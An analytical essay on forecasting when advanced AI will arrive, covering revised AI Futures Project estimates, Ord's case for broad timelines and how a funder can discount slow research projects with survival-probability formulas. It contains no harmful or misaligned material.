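
AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the new model behind the 2035 forecast. The model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario had, largely because the project now expected less help from AI before then. By April 2026 the project had reversed part of this change. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

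The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its AI. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive.

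They then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later, because matching it required AI's contribution to grow more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The filtered result needs caution because, if a model gave an observation a very low probability, the few simulations that match it have unusual inputs, and the model may be wrong in a way that those inputs don't correct. They called their analysis of what had gone wrong highly preliminary.

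Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

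Other people who took the report seriously did not fully accept the AI Futures Project's conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development. He also thought many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had already described a similar acceleration.

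### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala could not score most of the predictions because the dates had not yet passed, but they found little sign that expertise helped. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like earlier ones that had already failed.

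The shortest forecasts made in 2026 differ from this pattern. A prediction for 2027 is easier to test because it will soon prove right or wrong and relies on measured trends that earlier forecasters lacked, though it could still be wrong.

Studies of long-range forecasting in other subjects give mixed results. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods for borders than for nuclear weapons. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. Countries rarely build nuclear weapons within a year of deciding to, whereas a new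 AI system can overturn a forecast about AI within a day.

In recent years, forecasting panels have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. FRI has concluded from more recent benchmark results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

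People who follow AI more closely have also underestimated how much it would speed up progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher known for detailed forecasts, expected a speedup of only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

This doesn't mean the earliest forecast is always the best. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, which they raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. A few months later, METR's estimate implied that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings could be true, because the first concerns the pace of AI progress during 2025 and the second concerns how much AI helps researchers in late 2026.

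The funder has reason to move FRI's forecast dates earlier, given its record, but she can't work out from that record by how many years, because AI can pass benchmarks well before it changes ordinary work.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their probability for advanced AI's arrival over a wide range of years. On his view, if the funder can't tell from the record which forecaster is best, she should do the same rather than pick the one she finds most convincing.

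Ord's main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that they see more clearly than nearly all their equally informed peers. Ord points out that when someone disagrees with such a peer, the peer is right about half the time.

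Individual forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but in the distribution Ord cites, he gave only a 27% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by 2028, the single most likely year. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Someone who heard only "2030" might plan for 2029 to 2031 and ignore most of the possibilities. One reader of Ord's essay found even wider intervals in the AI Futures Project's forecasts for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

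Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He kept the same median in a July interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), although he said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. He expects some delay even after AI becomes extremely intelligent. Such a system might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never held a job, and he guesses that it could take another six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the work. He defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, so his forecast already includes some of this delay.

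Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts of a few experts would be a reasonable way to reflect their disagreement. Suppose the funder trusts two forecasters equally, and they give chances of 20% and 5% that AI arrives before 2028. Her estimate is the average, 12.5%. If new evidence persuades the first forecaster to say 50% and the second keeps the same estimate, hers rises to 27.5%, which is half as much of an increase as the first forecaster's.

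Giving forecasters equal weight makes sense only if they are equally well placed to judge. METR's researchers saw internal Anthropic data that almost nobody else has seen, which is a reason to give them more weight on how fast Anthropic is progressing, but a weaker reason to trust them on how quickly hospitals or ministries will change. Experts also read the same reports and talk to one another, so five who agree may provide much less evidence than five independent forecasters would.

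One reader replied to Ord that the disagreement among experts gave him little reason to change his forecast. He put about a 25% chance on AI research being fully automated within two and a half years and about 50% within five. He said that taking other experts' views into account made his distribution slightly wider and his median slightly later, but also raised his probability of very early arrival. He usually published figures closer to his view before this adjustment. If everyone published forecasts already adjusted towards everyone else's, the experts would seem to agree more than their separate evidence justified.

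This reader accepted that probabilities should cover a wide range. His five-year median implies a date of about 2031 for the automation of AI research. Ord's date of 2038 is for a more demanding threshold, so their forecasts are closer than the gap between the dates would imply. They disagree more sharply about which of the possible arrival dates people should focus their work on.

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are a harder test for Ord's approach. In March, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, while the project's forecasters now think top-expert-dominating AI could well arrive before 2028. Their estimates still leave a 35% to 65% chance that it won't. A group of colleagues who had studied the same report couldn't agree on which outcome was more likely.

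### How policy changes the arrival date

Companies and governments can change when advanced AI arrives, so forecasters have to make assumptions about what they will do. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has defined its forecasts as what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. Some of the differences between their earlier forecasts may therefore have come from different assumptions about politics.

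To turn a full-speed forecast into an ordinary one, the funder has to add her own estimate of a slowdown. Let q be the chance of a serious slowdown. Then:

P(arrival by year T) = (1 − q) × P(arrival by T at full speed) + q × P(arrival by T with a slowdown)

If advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed and a 20% chance with a slowdown, and the funder thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance of arrival by 2030 is 48%. Two people who agree about the technology could still forecast different dates because they disagree about what governments will do.

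AI companies slowed down at times in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September because of safety problems with its agents. That month, Amodei called on the industry to improve its systems more slowly, but KSL notes that he did so while METR was gathering the evidence that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed. A short pause at one company changes the arrival date of advanced AI very little if its competitors continue or if the company catches up afterwards.

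An international agreement could matter much more. Ord told Wiblin that he favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling reason to end it. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree to one if they can find ways to verify each other's compliance. He also recognises that companies might keep accumulating computing power and wait just below the permitted limit, ready to race once governments lifted it. AI would then arrive later than it would without a moratorium, but the final stage of development could be faster. But if the moratorium lasted long enough, people might come to see it as normal, and investors might lose interest in the technology.

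Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) treats the arrival date as a choice and weighs the safety gained by waiting against the benefits that waiting would postpone. If the date is a choice, a forecast of early arrival can help prevent what it predicts. If governments read that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 and stop companies from building one, a later arrival wouldn't prove that the forecasters had misjudged the technology. Work in the funder's own field could also delay arrival, since better inspection methods would make an agreement to slow down easier to enforce.

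## Discounting a project by the chance that AI arrives first

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. Under his full distribution, a field that takes ten years to mature, starting in 2026, has roughly a 59% chance of maturing before AI arrives, and one that takes thirteen years has just under 50%. The extra three years make the field somewhat riskier, but a funder who treated the median as a deadline would wrongly see the ten-year field as safe and the thirteen-year field as pointless.

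To value slow work, the funder therefore needs the survival probability S(t), the chance that AI has not arrived within t years. She can calculate it from any forecast that gives probabilities for a range of dates.

### The basic rule

Suppose a project is worth V if it pays off after t years and nothing if AI arrives first. The project succeeds with probability S(t), so:

Expected value = V × S(t)

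If a different project worth A pays off immediately, the slow project is better when V × S(t) is greater than A, so V must be more than 1/S(t) times A. If the slow project has a 50% chance of finishing in time, V must be more than twice A. If it has a 25% chance, V must be more than four times A.

Ord applies this rule to books in his essay for Forethought. If a book takes five years to have an effect and there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive later. It is still the better choice if, before this discount, it is more than 1.25 times as good as something that has an effect immediately.

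The funder's policy paper takes a year, so AI could also arrive before it is finished. When the alternative takes s years, a slower project that takes t years must be S(s)/S(t) times as good to match it. Under Ord's distribution, the field that takes ten years to build would have to be about 1.7 times as good as the paper.

Most projects produce benefits over several years, so the funder should multiply each year's benefit by that year's survival probability and add up the results. A project that produced half its benefits after five years and half after twelve would keep 65% of its value under Ord's distribution, because the survival probabilities for those years are 80% and 50%.

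If the funder pays for the field in ten equal annual instalments and stops when AI arrives, she can expect to pay about 80% of the full budget. She would get 59% of the value for 80% of the cost, or 73% as much value per dollar as she would without the risk. To match immediate work, the field would then need to be only about 1.4 times as good per dollar before accounting for the risk. This saving matters only if the unspent money would be equally useful after AI arrives.

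### When part of the value survives

Some work stays useful after AI arrives. If k is the fraction of the project's value that survives, then:

Expected value = V × [S(t) + k × (1 − S(t))]

The formula reduces to the basic rule when k is 0, and the arrival date makes no difference when k is 1. A value above 1 means AI makes the work more valuable, as it might for a system that detects dangerous biological agents.

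Suppose the new field would lose all its value as a source of reports, but the trust its researchers had built with officials would preserve 30% of the field's total value. The field's expected value under Ord's distribution would then rise from 59% of V to 71%. At k = 3, it would be 183% of V, and the funder would gain from an earlier arrival if the work was ready in time.

The fraction k has to cover unfinished work as well as finished work. The field may have trained most of its researchers if AI arrives in year nine, but held only a few workshops if it arrives in year two. The funder can estimate k separately for early, middle and late arrivals and weight each estimate by the probability of that arrival time. A single figure based on the completed field would overstate the grant's value.

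### Projects of three, seven and eleven years

Ord's essay also divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% in later terms. The first three of these terms end about three, seven and eleven years after March 2026. The table assumes that AI makes an unfinished project worthless.

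| Time until the project pays off | Value kept, Ord | How much better than immediate work it must be | Value kept, Kokotajlo | How much better than immediate work it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | 90% | 1.1 times | 72% | 1.4 times |
| About 7 years | 71% (interpolated) | 1.4 times | 37% | 2.7 times |
| About 11 years | 54% (interpolated) | 1.8 times | 24% | 4.2 times |

The interpolated figures assume that Ord's survival probability falls in a straight line from 80% after five years to 50% after twelve. Ord also forecasts a later milestone, transformative AI, while Kokotajlo forecasts top-expert-dominating AI. Part of the gap between the columns could therefore be the time between those two events, so the funder should use the column whose milestone would end her project's usefulness.

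The Kokotajlo column is also out of date. Under the AI Futures Project's full-speed forecasts from November, a project due to pay off at the start of 2028 had only a 35% to 65% chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives. Even though the project would take little more than a year, it would have to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as immediate work to be worth choosing.

These differences shrink if some of the work's value survives the arrival of AI. If none survives, a ten-year project keeps 59% of its value in expectation under Ord's distribution and about 27% under the older Kokotajlo distribution. If 30% survives, the figures become 71% and 49%. The funder may not be able to settle which forecaster is right, but she can often increase k, the share that survives, for example by publishing data that AI systems could use or by giving researchers time to work directly with officials.

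### How often the best option stays best

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI forecasts. He doesn't derive this figure, but readers can test it by assuming a typical gap between people's best and second-best options.

Suppose the values of a person's options follow a power law, in which most options are modest and a few are far better. Let m be the median ratio between the best option and the second best, so that half of people have a larger ratio and half a smaller one. If the best option is slow and the second best pays off immediately, then:

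Chance that the slow option stays best = S(t)^(log 2 / log m)

The table uses Ord's distribution and assumes that AI destroys all the value of an unfinished project.

| Median ratio of best to second best | Slow option takes 5 years | Slow option takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 43% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 59% |
| 3 | 87% | 71% |

Ord's guess fits a median ratio of about 1.5. He also thinks work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours immediate direct work. If this neglect made the immediate option 1.5 times as valuable, his guess would fit a median ratio of a little over 2. Both ratios are plausible, given his remark that the best option is often several times better than the second best.

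His guess would be too optimistic for someone who accepted the Kokotajlo distribution. With a median ratio of 2, a five-year option would stay best about 55% of the time and a ten-year option only 27%. But the test is biased against slow work because it assumes that the second-best option is immediate. A person choosing between a PhD and a book faces a similar delay either way, so the arrival date may barely affect which is better.

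### Why the discount rate can change over time

Investors usually discount a future payment by a fixed percentage for each year they have to wait. A constant yearly chance of AI arriving has the same effect. If the chance is h, the survival probability is:

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

If the chance that AI arrives is 5% a year, a ten-year project keeps 60% of its value and a twenty-year project keeps 36%. A project must be worth about 5.3% more for each extra year it takes to make up for the delay.

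Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, explain this with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the fruit first. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, at rate r, the bird should value a meal worth V at time T as e^(−rT) × V. This is the continuous version of the formula above.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of AI arriving, however. Suppose the funder thinks there are two possibilities, each with a probability of 50%. In a fast world, AI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year that it hasn't already arrived. In a slow world, the chance is 2%. The overall survival probability is the average of the two:

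S(t) = 0.5 × 0.8^t + 0.5 × 0.98^t

The average chance of arrival in the first year is 11%. The table compares the funder's uncertain forecast with one that fixes the yearly chance at 11%.

| Years without arrival | Survival probability, two worlds | Survival probability, fixed 11% | Probability of being in the fast world | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 11% |
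| 5 | 62% | 56% | 27% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 46% | 31% | 12% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 34% | 10% | 2% | 2.3% |

A fixed rate of 11% would lead her to undervalue a twenty-year project by more than two-thirds. The project would have a 67% chance of finishing in time in the slow world and almost no chance in the fast world, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the slow world. Making the fast world even faster would therefore hardly change that value.

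Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this pattern is general. If someone is uncertain about a constant risk, their discount rate should fall as the delay gets longer. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that the calculation weights each possible rate by its probability. For one particular spread of possible rates, with an average of c, the result is a simple formula:

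S(t) = 1 / (1 + ct)

If c is 5%, the discount rate starts at 5% a year and falls to about 1.4% by year fifty. The project has a 29% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 8% under a known, continuous rate of 5%. According to Dasgupta and Maskin, the economist Martin Weitzman reached the same result when he argued that governments should use lower discount rates for benefits further in the future.

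The result depends on the risk being constant in each possible world. AI is improving, so the yearly chance of arrival may rise before it falls. Ord's percentiles imply an average yearly chance of about 3.5% for the first three years, about 6% for the next nine, and 1.8% from then until year 100. Under the Kokotajlo distribution, the yearly chance also rises, from about 10% in the first three years to 15% in the next four, before returning to about 10%. If the funder used a discount rate that only fell, it would not reflect the early rise in risk that both forecasts imply.

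### How the forecast changes after a year without AI

If AI hasn't arrived after some time, the funder has to recalculate the chance that a project will finish. The standard rule, which *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out, is to divide the survival probability for the later date by the survival probability for the date already reached:

Chance of reaching year b, having reached year a = S(b) / S(a)

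In the two-world example, a ten-year project starts with a 46% chance of finishing before AI arrives. If AI hasn't arrived after five years, the chance rises to 75%, partly because only five years of work remain and partly because the fast world now looks less likely. The second reason also helps new projects, so a ten-year project started at that point would have a 63% chance of finishing in time.

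Dasgupta and Maskin point out that someone who reasons this way becomes more willing to wait as time passes. They count this against Sozou's model as an explanation of human behaviour, because people often lose patience as a reward gets closer. For the funder, this growing willingness to wait is a reason not to abandon a half-finished field just because she had expected AI to arrive by now.

Under Ord's distribution, by contrast, a new project's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives falls at first as years pass without it. A five-year book started in 2026 has an 80% chance of appearing in time. If transformative AI hasn't arrived five years later, another such book started then would have about a 73% chance, because Ord's yearly chance of arrival is higher in the second period. A new project's chance of finishing in time would start to rise only much later.

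During a year, the funder also learns how quickly AI is improving, and this evidence can outweigh the fact that advanced AI hasn't arrived. Top-expert-dominating AI didn't arrive in the first ten months of 2026, yet the AI Futures Project forecast an earlier arrival at the end of that period than at the start. The rule S(b)/S(a) gives the right answer only when the funder has learned nothing except that AI hasn't arrived, so she should recalculate from a new forecast whenever she can.

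### Applying the rule to science as a whole

Science may have the longest lag to which anyone has applied this kind of discount. The economist Matt Clancy wrote *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds scientific research and work on reducing catastrophic risks. He asks whether faster science would still be good for humanity if it also helped people create deadly viruses.

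Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. He estimates that discoveries take 20 years to become technology in the richest countries and another 54 years to reach the average person worldwide. After those 74 years, incomes in every later year would be about 0.25% lower than without the pause. The lost year of science would also set back progress in health by about seven months.

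The one benefit of pausing science for a year is to delay the period Clancy calls the "time of perils". He assumes this period will begin around 2038, when biotechnology will let small groups engineer dangerous viruses, raising people's annual risk of death. During the extra year, something else, such as transformative AI, might remove the danger.

He discounts both effects by the chance that the world changes too much for past trends to predict the effects of science. He sets this chance at a constant 2% a year, of which 1.6 percentage points come from transformative AI and the rest from other catastrophes and economic upheavals. He bases the AI figure on a panel whose members put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. His model assumes that the extra year of science makes no difference to welfare after such a change, so k is 0 in the formula above.

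If the change has a 2% chance of happening each year, a benefit that takes 74 years to arrive has a 22% chance of arriving first. The time of perils begins after 15 years in Clancy's model, so it has a 74% chance of beginning before the change. The discount therefore reduces the benefits of science much more than the harm. Clancy chose a higher rate than his forecasters' answers implied, knowing this would strengthen the case for a pause.

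His estimates of the danger come from the superforecasters and the biosecurity experts in FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament. The table shows the results of his preferred model, in which progress in health gradually slows. The return, which leaves out the risk of extinction, is how much more welfare a dollar spent on science produces than a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Source of forecast | Extra risk of death per year | Return on science | Extra risk of extinction per year | Value of the future at which a pause becomes better |
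|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 times | 0.00016% | About 19,000 years of today's global welfare |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 times | 0.023% | About 95 years of today's global welfare |

Without a time of perils, the return would be 69-fold. The extra yearly risk of death would have to reach about 0.13% to cancel that return, more than three times the experts' estimate. Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy whatever people might have enjoyed after the world changed. By the experts' figures, someone who expects humanity to flourish for even a few centuries should prefer the pause.

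Clancy thinks there is about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. He also gives even odds that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would come too late, and even odds that faster science would help end the danger. Multiplying the remaining 25% by one half twice gives about a 6% chance that faster science would raise extinction risk on the scale the experts fear. He is reluctant to draw a final verdict from this, because a small chance of an enormous loss could still dominate the calculation. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

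The returns also depend heavily on the 2% rate. If it were 5%, the chance of reaching year 74 would fall from 22% to about 2%, and the expected number of years of benefits after that would fall from 50 to 20. With a stable population, the value of the higher incomes would drop by about 96%. Clancy says he has little confidence in a constant rate, and he prefers the model with slowing health progress partly because it relies less on the distant future.

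Ord's distribution changes the result much less, even though its median is about 20 years earlier than the one implied by Clancy's rate. It includes a 10% chance that transformative AI won't arrive within 100 years. A benefit 74 years away therefore has a 16% to 22% chance of arriving before transformative AI, depending on how one interpolates between the median and the 100-year point. For research with such a long lag, the chance that AI arrives very late matters more than the median forecast.

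The model leaves out AI that does science without transforming society. Clancy focuses on biology partly because academic researchers still make most of its fundamental advances, whereas a few companies drive progress in AI. But if AI tools shortened the lag from 74 years to 40, the chance of the benefits arriving in time would double to 45%. The same tools could make the time of perils start sooner. In Clancy's simpler model, the return on science under the experts' forecast is 227 times if a pause could delay that period by a year, and 305 times if the period begins immediately and a pause can't delay it.

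He also doesn't model what AI systems would do with the science people had already completed. If they could repeat a year of human research within days, k would be close to 0, as he assumes. But AI systems might still need records of how patients fared over ten years, which they couldn't produce faster than people could. If a quarter of the value survived for reasons like this, a benefit due in year 74 would keep 42% of its value instead of 22%.

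## When early work is worth more than late work

The chance that AI arrives first lowers the value of slow projects, but the funder can't use that alone to decide which work to pay for this year and which to leave until 2035. A year of research costs about the same at either time, but it may be worth far more at one than at the other. Ord described five effects that cause this difference in his 2014 essay. Nearsightedness, his term for the difficulty of seeing which work will matter when the need is far off, favours waiting. The other four, course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth, favour starting early.

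Ord thought specific research on a danger decades away could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work that increases or redirects later labour could be worth ten times as much. He offered no data for either guess, but if both are right and share a baseline, a year of early capacity-building is worth more than a hundred times a year of early direct research.

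### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another danger was greater, that regulation mattered more than technical work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Later tools might also have let her do the work in a fraction of the time.

Several moderate losses can combine to remove nine-tenths of an early project's value. Suppose the project faces four separate problems: the wrong danger, the wrong approach, duplication by others and poor tools. If each removes 44% of the value that remains, slightly less than a tenth of the original value is left.

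Predicting research is hard even a year ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, predicted its own progress on five research problems and later graded the results from 1 to 5. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, the grade matched the prediction in five of ten cases over 2015 and 2016 and missed by two points or more in four. MIRI's own progress is probably easier to predict than whether anyone will need the results in 2040.

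Being unable to foresee how AI will develop matters less when a result would be useful in many possible futures. A method for checking how many chips a data centre contains could help inspectors whatever kind of AI runs on them, whereas a procedure written around the quirks of one company's current model could be useless within two years. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less excited about plans that depend on the details of today's world and to spend less time on daily AI news.

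Waiting also helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. A commenter on Ord's 2014 essay argued that concrete research teaches people things that abstract planning cannot. Ord partly agreed, and wanted some specialist research early to find out whether a danger was credible and which parts of it to study, and to win the academic respect that attracts other researchers. He later added, crediting Cotton-Barratt, that early direct work is a hedge against the danger arriving sooner than expected.

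### Course setting

If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early improves all the work that follows. For example, according to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into the question and concluded that he had been completely wrong. By about 2003, MIRI had turned to making such AI safe. It had worked toward the wrong goal for three years, and would have wasted far more effort if it had changed course ten years later.

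The benefit of an early correction depends on how much work it affects. In a field whose labour grows 25% a year for twenty years, the first ten years contain only about 10% of the total labour. A correction in year ten would still reach the other 90%, so a fast-growing field apparently loses little by waiting for better information, provided its early direction is easy to reverse. That direction can become hard to reverse once the field has trained hundreds of people in one method, because its employees, supervisors and funders all expect that method to continue.

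When MIRI changed direction again in 2020, some employees left because the organisation was moving away from the research that suited them best. A change of direction therefore has to improve later work by enough to make up for the skills lost. The new direction also has to be right, and planners can see no further ahead than researchers. A funder who redirects a field every year to follow the latest forecast may never let any project finish.

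### Self-improvement

Skills are worth more to someone who has many years left to use them. Suppose a researcher can spend two years on training that raises her output by 50%. If she has N years before AI makes her work obsolete, training is better when:

1.5 × (N − 2) > N

Suppose a researcher can either start work now or first spend two years on training that makes her 50% more productive, and that her work stops adding value once advanced AI arrives. Training first gets more done only if AI arrives more than six years from now. If it arrives after five years, training leaves her with the equivalent of 4.5 years of untrained work, so she would do better to start immediately. If it arrives after twelve years, training gives her the equivalent of fifteen years of untrained work instead of twelve.

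She can compare the options without knowing when AI will arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive after three years or fifteen, training gives her an average of 10.5 years' worth of work, compared with 9 without it. The late case affects the average more because it contains most of her working years. The comparison would change if work just before AI arrives were much more valuable than work at other times, because in the early case she would spend most of that period in a classroom.

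Ord applies the same reasoning to organisations. A charity that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 benefits every year afterwards. He counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. A contact in a ministry may not count, since they may leave after an election. Much training is also excluded. For example, a researcher who spends two years becoming an expert programmer gains little if an automated coder appears the year after.

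### Growth

Growth differs from self-improvement because a field's recruits can recruit others. Ord thought that an hour of early movement-building (persuading others to join a cause) could very well produce a hundred hours of later labour. If the labour resulting from that hour grew at the same rate as the field, it would reach a hundred hours in about 21 years at 25% annual growth, or about 48 years at 10%.

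The table tracks the size of a field that starts with 100 researchers. The last two columns assume that growth levels off at 1,000 researchers, because fields eventually run out of people who are easy to recruit, and that the field has a 5% chance each year of collapsing completely. These columns show the average size over all outcomes, including collapse.

| Years | 10% growth | 25% growth | 10% growth, with plateau and collapse | 25% growth, with plateau and collapse |
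|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 305 | 125 | 236 |
| 10 | 259 | 931 | 155 | 558 |
| 20 | 673 | 8,674 | 241 | 358 |

With a plateau and a risk of collapse, the faster field has a larger expected size after ten years than after twenty, because it stops growing soon after year ten but could still collapse in any later year. After that, the funder would gain more by protecting the field than by recruiting for it. Cutting the yearly chance of collapse from 5% to 3% would raise the expected size in year twenty by about half.

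The plateau also changes the value of one extra recruit at the start. If everyone in the field is equally good at attracting others and we ignore collapse, the recruit would add about 384 person-years of labour over twenty years in the faster field without a plateau. With the plateau, the recruit would add only about 40, because the field would have reached it anyway, only a little later. In the slower field, which doesn't reach the plateau within twenty years, the recruit would add about 60. The funder should therefore ask how much a field's growth depends on her money, since a field that is already growing fast may not need it.

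Rapid growth can also cause a movement to collapse. Ord warned that it might lower the average quality of the movement's ideas, change its values or make it less stable. In his 2026 essay, he adds that if advanced AI arrives late, after people working on AI risk have spent years predicting dramatic changes that didn't happen, the public may come to see their ideas as discredited. The field would then be most likely to lose influence in the scenarios where it had the most time to grow.

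### Serial depth

Research might need an early start if it has many stages that must follow one another, because late recruits couldn't work on all the stages at once. Ord illustrated this property, serial depth, with a skyscraper, whose tenth storey can't be built before the ninth. It was the effect he felt least certain about. He didn't know how early such research should start, and his business examples covered a couple of years at most. Crop breeding involves longer sequences, since breeders like Borlaug have to wait for each harvest.

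Suppose the funder's inspection field needs 200 person-years of separate tests and three consecutive stages of theory that take six years each. Twenty people could finish the tests in ten years, and 200 people could finish them in one, but the theory would take eighteen years either way. If AI arrives in year fifteen, the theory would have been finished in time if work had started three years earlier, but not if the funder had hired ten times as many people.

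*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how anyone could tell when a crash programme could build AGI, identifies two kinds of research that are especially hard to speed up with money. In the first, researchers have to solve one problem before they can start on the next. In the second, results come back slowly, for example because a machine has to train for a long time in the physical world. Testing the behaviour of existing AI models has neither constraint, so many teams can do it at once. Theoretical work may be an extreme case of the first kind. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, expect that a new generation of researchers will have to learn today's imperfect concepts before anyone can replace them.

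Economists have a standard formula for the gain from adding researchers:

Growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The constant θ sets the overall speed. Serial depth affects λ, which describes how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4, which means that doubling the number makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

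With λ at 3/4, a funder who wanted to finish a ten-year programme in five years would need 2.5 times as many researchers and 26% more labour in total. To finish in one year, she would need more than 21 times as many researchers and a little over twice the total labour. By this formula, research that starts late requires more labour but is never impossible to finish in time.

Trammell (2026) rejects that implication in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He argues that a project can usefully absorb only so many researchers at any moment, although better tools can raise that limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for instance, would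 let engineers test many changes at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with the related point that a growing workforce would do the easily divided tasks first and eventually have little to do but wait for experiments.

Existing data don't yet show where that limit lies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. But it also notes that researchers often can't find any measure of effort that explains progress better than assuming effort has no influence. Even a reliable value of λ would reflect several causes of diminishing returns, since ten teams may duplicate one another's work without any of them having to wait. Trammell says the limit itself has barely been studied. He suggests giving the same research problem to progressively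 larger groups of AI agents and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

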